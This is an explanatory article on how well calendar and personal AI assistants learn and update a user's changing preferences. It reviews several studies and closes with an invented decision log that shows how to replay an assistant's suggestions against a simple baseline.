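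A week is also very short for learning about a calendar, since Mitchell's group had estimated that CAP needed a month or two. It is too short for a timetable to change, so the test couldn't show whether the program had learned a preference or a constraint.

Yorke-Smith concluded that the evaluation had paid too little attention to whether the system was useful and easy to use, and that some questions can be answered only by having people use an assistant in their normal work. He acknowledged that this takes much more development, because people won't rely on a prototype that keeps failing. In *PTIME*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2011) did evaluate how useful people found the system, but usefulness alone doesn't show that the system learned.

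### When a question is worth the trouble

Watching takes no effort from the user and is a good way to learn trade-offs she would find hard to put into numbers. People can easily choose between two schedules, but few could say how many minutes of a meeting they would give up to have it in the morning. But a choice shows only what she preferred among the options she had, and the program may not know what those were.

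Answering questions about preferences takes effort, and Berry and colleagues noted that people are reluctant to make that effort unless the benefit is clear or their employer insists. Their answers can also be wrong, and asking can create preferences they didn't have before. These problems are worst for abstract questions about importance. People are probably more reliable about facts and reasons. In SRI's interviews, people readily explained that they avoided Friday afternoons because of child care and avoided late meetings on carpool days. A program could hardly have worked out those reasons from a calendar.

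So an assistant should mostly watch, and ask only about the user's reasons and about changes it has grounds to expect. Suppose it needs three wrong suggestions to learn a weekly meeting's new time, and answering a question is as much trouble as correcting one suggestion. Then asking "Will this meeting stay at 8:30 next semester?" is worthwhile if the chance of a change is more than one in three. For a professor's meetings with students, the chance may well be that high in January, when her class times change, but probably not in mid-October.

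## Checking a present-day assistant for outdated habits

Assistants built on language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) now infer a user's preferences from past conversations, files or whatever is on her screen. Mitchell's group set four conditions for a learning apprentice in 1994, and they still work as a checklist:

1. The program is useful before it has learned anything about its user.
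2. Its mistakes are tolerable.
3. It learns a habit in less time than the habit lasts.
4. The user's decisions depend on facts the program can observe.

Although broad prior knowledge makes a language model useful on the first day, and access to e-mail and files lets it observe far more than CAP could, neither makes its mistakes more tolerable. A long memory can shorten the learning time, but it also preserves habits that the user has dropped.

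### Useful on the first day

Unlike CAP, a language model can guess from general knowledge that a funder's visit matters more than a weekly catch-up, even with no record of the user's earlier decisions.

In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well such guesses work in a calendar. They invented ten users in two organizations, basing the roles on interviews and real calendars, and gave each user a hidden set of priorities, such as meeting deadlines or looking after staff. At 104 points in a simulated year, five meetings overlapped and the model had to accept exactly one. It could learn from the user's last twenty decisions.

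A random choice would be right 20 percent of the time. GPT-5 was right 65 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62 percent, so prior knowledge helped a lot. But the models hardly improved with experience. GPT-5's error rate was only 9 percent lower in the last quarter of the year than in the first, a drop from about 37 percent to 33 if it fell steadily.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for choosing the right meeting and for using a short written list of the user's priorities. Its error rate fell from 45 percent to 12, and it made 76 percent fewer errors in the last quarter than in the first. The untrained model, given the same list to write in, still had an error rate of 41 percent. So a model can learn one person's priorities over a year of conflicts, but this one needed training as well as a memory.

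The 12 percent may make PEARL look better than it is, because the same generator produced the training and test calendars, and PEARL may have learned the kinds of priorities that generator assigns. The untrained models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. More importantly for outdated habits, each user's priorities stayed the same all year, so the test measured how well a model learned priorities but not how well it adjusted when they changed.

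Prior knowledge helps less in working out what one person wants at a particular moment. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen and decides when to offer help. Ten people used it for a week during their normal work, and six of them got no helpful suggestions on the first day.

Coco learned from thumbs up, thumbs down, dismissals and requests for help. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its offers that users welcomed with the share of times they wanted an offer and got one, rose from 0.199 to 0.515 out of 1. All six of those users later got suggestions they rated as helpful. Coco took days to learn, compared with a month or two for CAP.

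Some of the improvement may not come from learning, though. The study had no comparison group whose Coco stayed the same, and it counted a missed occasion only when a user asked for help. If people asked less often as the week went on, the score would have risen without any learning.

### What the assistant can observe

Unlike CAP, a present-day assistant can look up which rooms are free. It can also read the e-mail in which a student asks to meet on Friday. But having more records doesn't make the user's next decision easy to predict.

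Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, used 1.9 million phone screenshots from twenty people, covering four weeks and about 1,800 hours of use. A model that can read images turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The researchers trained a separate copy of their predictor, LongNAP, for each person. Each copy learned from the first two weeks of data, and the researchers used the third week to check progress and the fourth to test it, so the training data always came before the test data.

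LongNAP took a person's last sixteen actions, searched its memory of that person's earlier behavior, and predicted the next eight. Another model graded each prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person actually did. LongNAP averaged 0.38, and the best alternative, Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples from the person's past, averaged 0.27. Only 17.1 percent of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means that the main actions were right but some details or the order were wrong. Among the tenth of predictions in which LongNAP was most confident, 25.9 percent scored that high.

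These numbers are low partly because a phone user can do thousands of things next, whereas CAP chose among six weekdays. Each action lasted about fifteen seconds on average, so eight of them cover only about two minutes. Predicting what someone will do in those minutes is quite different from predicting where she will hold her meetings next month. The comparison also lacks a default baseline. One of the twenty people used the phone almost exclusively for online surveys, and a program that always predicted another survey might have done well for that person.

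Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that a screen gives a narrow view of someone's life. It won't show that a professor agreed to a new meeting time in the corridor. Li, Kim and colleagues make a similar point about calendars, which don't record that someone is tired or in no mood for meetings. An assistant may also fail to connect the facts it does have. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants could use chats, calendars and locations to warn of a likely mistake, such as asking about a train to Newark when the calendar has a flight from JFK. All eight set-ups scored between 8 and 13 percent.

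### When a mistake is tolerable

If CAP suggested the wrong day, the secretary saw "Tuesday" in a field and typed over it. A language model might instead offer Tuesday in the third sentence of an e-mail. If the rest of the e-mail is good, the outdated habit is easier to miss, and a user who rewrites the sentence may not leave a clear override for the assistant to learn from.

Mistakes do more harm when the assistant acts by itself. Shaikh and colleagues released a demonstration, SleepWalk, that passes LongNAP's predictions to another program to carry out. If 26 percent of LongNAP's most confident predictions were good enough to act on, then by the formula for CAP's suggestions, acting on them would be worthwhile only when a mistake causes less than about 35 percent as much work as a correct action saves. That might be true of opening the wrong app, but hardly of sending the wrong message.

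Better models will make fewer mistakes, but how much harm a mistake does depends on what the user lets the assistant do. Shao and colleagues warn that an assistant like theirs can adapt too closely to temporary behavior, and they want users to be able to inspect, edit and reset what it has learned.

### Whether models follow a changed preference

An assistant that keeps every conversation keeps outdated statements too. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a statement has stopped being true.

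The test uses six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users, about 163,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per user. Some life events change users' preferences, and the users mention these events without stating their new preferences. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion but wants direct frameworks after she becomes a chief executive. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to pick the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which suits her old preference.

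The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of the 4,245 questions correctly, and the average was 26.3 percent. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from random guessing, which was possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversations.

Outdated preferences explain only a little of this poor performance. The models averaged 27.9 percent on preferences that had never changed and 25.1 percent on those that had. Their wrong answers matched the old preference 29.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they had spread their errors evenly over the four wrong options. Most of that excess comes from the histories generated by one model, o3, where the figure was 38.2 percent. For the other two generators it was 25.7 and 24.6 percent, about what an even spread would give.

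A smaller experiment is better evidence that models miss changes. It tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. The researchers shortened each history to the conversations about the old preference, the life event and, if there were any, the new preference. They also tried adding one sentence in which the user states the change, and having each model answer from its own notes on the shortened history. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

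| What the model had to go on | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| The model's notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

The added sentence helped a lot, which suggests that the models often failed to work out the new preference from the event. Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so finding the relevant ones wasn't the models' main difficulty.

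To check that the new preference could be inferred, the researchers gave three people the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event. A majority of the three picked the intended new preference for 87 percent of 60 questions. On the 42 questions where all three did so, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 76 percent with the full history. The people had an easier task, since they read one conversation instead of six months of them. Still, the large gap between two recent models is a good reason to test the particular assistant one uses.

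#### How the assistant searches its memory

Many assistants search the history for the passages most similar to the current request instead of giving the model all of it. When Li, Paranjape and colleagues replaced the history with the ten best keyword matches, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52 to 42 percent. A conversation about becoming a chief executive doesn't mention how the user likes her questions answered, so a search for the preference usually misses it. The keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5 percent of the questions, less than the 22.1 percent expected from picking turns at random.

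*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a related weakness in a case study of one user's changing dietary preferences. Similarity search could not rank outdated records lower. A summary that a model repeatedly consolidated did better.

Jiang and colleagues also found that scores varied with the kind of memory used. They built 200 users from more than a million anonymized social-media interactions, then asked questions after a preference had changed or a temporary interest had ended. GPT-5.5 scored 79.7 percent with a running text summary, 73.1 percent with the full history, and 56.9 percent with Mem0, a memory product that retrieves stored facts by similarity.

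Surprisingly, a summary helped here even though notes hurt in *HorizonBench*. This may be because repeated behavior is easier to summarize than a change the model has to infer from one event. GPT-6 Astra's results offer some support for this, since it scored 35 percent when a later conversation expressed the new preference and 20 percent when the event was the only evidence.

*STALE* (2026) points out that ordinary memory tests mainly check whether a model can recover old information, and rarely whether it can tell that a new observation has made that information invalid. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will adapt when its user's habits change.

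#### How long preferences last

Li, Paranjape and colleagues also surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again at the next survey.

After 17.5 percent of the 470 experiences in the main analysis, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An average of 2.6 ratings moved in those cases, so the chance that a particular one of the six would change this way was

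$$0.175 \times \frac{2.6}{6} \approx 0.076$$

If someone has one such experience every two weeks, and it always affects the same preference, that preference would last about 26 weeks on average. This figure is rough, because some of the movement is presumably noise (people rarely give the same rating twice) and 87 percent of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training. But it is fairly close to the four months that Mitchell's group estimated for a professor's timetable. An assistant that needs a week of examples has plenty of time to learn such a preference.

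### What is still an analogy

The evidence that accuracy dips when the semester changes comes from two professors' calendars and from programs that learned only from meetings. A language model can read the new timetable in an e-mail, so we can only infer by analogy that its accuracy would dip too.

The newer studies support parts of the analogy. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon often missed a change the user had only implied, but the users were simulated and the questions were about replies in conversation. LongNAP learned from real people for only a month, and Coco for only a week. PEARL handled a year of calendar conflicts, but for users whose priorities never changed. None of these studies followed an assistant through a new semester on a real calendar, so a user who wants to know how well hers will adapt has to test it on her own decisions.

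### Replaying a log of decisions

Anyone with a few months of recorded decisions can run such a test:

1. List the decisions in time order, with the facts that were available when the user made each one.
2. Mark the dates when something changed, and the kinds of decision that each change should have affected. Do this before looking at any scores, because it's tempting to find a change wherever the assistant did badly.
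3. For each decision, give the assistant only earlier records and ask for a suggestion. Ask five times in separate sessions, take the most common answer, and note how many of the five agree. Then add the user's actual choice to the records.
4. Write down what a recent-default baseline would suggest. Here it is the most common of the last five choices, with ties going to the value chosen most recently.
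5. After each change, count how many affected decisions the assistant gets wrong before it gets two in a row right. A single correct suggestion may be luck.
6. Work out accuracy and coverage at different levels of agreement, separately for the periods before and after the change.

The easiest mistake is to let later information into the replay. A memory the assistant saved in March may already contain the new habit, so the replay should start with an empty memory and build it up again. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting off every database at the time of the question. It's also better to use decisions the user made without seeing the assistant's suggestions.

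Agreement among repeated answers is a simple substitute for the confidence scores that CAP and the MIT agent computed. Shaikh and colleagues measured confidence in much the same way, by how similar twenty predictions were to one another.

Here is an invented log. A professor sees students on Tuesdays and visitors on Wednesdays. A new semester begins after decision 10, and she moves her student meetings to Thursdays. (The baseline starts with five earlier choices: Wednesday, three Tuesdays and Wednesday.)

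| Decision | Meeting with | She chose | Assistant | Answers agreeing | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | student | Tue | Tue | 5 | Tue |
| 2 | student | Tue | Tue | 5 | Tue |
| 3 | student | Tue | Tue | 4 | Tue |
| 4 | visitor | Wed | Wed | 5 | Tue |
| 5 | student | Tue | Tue | 5 | Tue |
| 6 | student | Tue | Wed | 3 | Tue |
| 7 | student | Tue | Tue | 4 | Tue |
| 8 | visitor | Wed | Wed | 5 | Tue |
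| 9 | student | Tue | Tue | 5 | Tue |
| 10 | student | Tue | Tue | 5 | Tue |
| **11** | student | Thu | Tue | 5 | Tue |
| 12 | visitor | Wed | Wed | 5 | Tue |
| 13 | student | Thu | Tue | 5 | Wed |
| 14 | student | Thu | Tue | 4 | Thu |
| 15 | student | Thu | Tue | 3 | Thu |
| 16 | visitor | Wed | Wed | 5 | Thu |
| 17 | student | Thu | Tue | 3 | Thu |
| 18 | student | Thu | Thu | 3 | Thu |
| 19 | student | Thu | Thu | 4 | Thu |
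| 20 | visitor | Wed | Wed | 5 | Thu |

The assistant gets 14 of the 20 right and the baseline gets 13, so the assistant looks slightly more accurate overall, but the comparison changes when the meetings are separated by kind.

| Decisions | Number | Assistant right | Baseline right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, before the change | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Students, after the change | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Visitors, whole log | 5 | 5 | 0 |

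The assistant has learned that visitors come on Wednesdays, which the baseline can't learn. But the assistant gets five student meetings wrong before it recovers, while the baseline gets only two wrong. If she schedules one student meeting a week, the assistant is out of date for more than a month.

Withholding the less certain suggestions helps only partly.

| Agreement required | Coverage | Accuracy |
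|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 70% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 80% | 81% |
| 5 of 5 | 60% | 83% |

When all five answers agree, the assistant is right all seven times before the change and three times out of five after it. Both mistakes are student meetings that it puts on Tuesday. If it had been allowed to book in those cases, it would have booked the wrong day twice in the first week or two of the semester, when she had the most reason to trust it because of its earlier record.

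One change is too little to judge an assistant by. After the change, the baseline is right and the assistant is wrong on three student meetings, and the reverse never happens. If the two were equally good and each such meeting were a coin toss, the baseline would come out ahead on all three one time in eight. The same result at each of three semester boundaries would make it nine out of nine, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times.

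#### Finding the cause

The user can run two more replays to find out why the assistant was slow. In one, she adds a sentence before decision 11: "My student meetings are on Thursdays this semester." In the other, she omits that sentence and deletes the old student meetings from the assistant's records.

If the sentence fixes the problem, the assistant can use the new habit but couldn't infer it quickly, and telling it the new timetable each semester is an easy fix. If only deleting the old records works, they are outweighing her statement, and she needs a way to remove them. If neither works, the assistant may be missing some fact about student meetings that more records won't provide. Both replays should keep the visitors on Wednesdays. If one doesn't, that fix has also removed a habit that was still correct.
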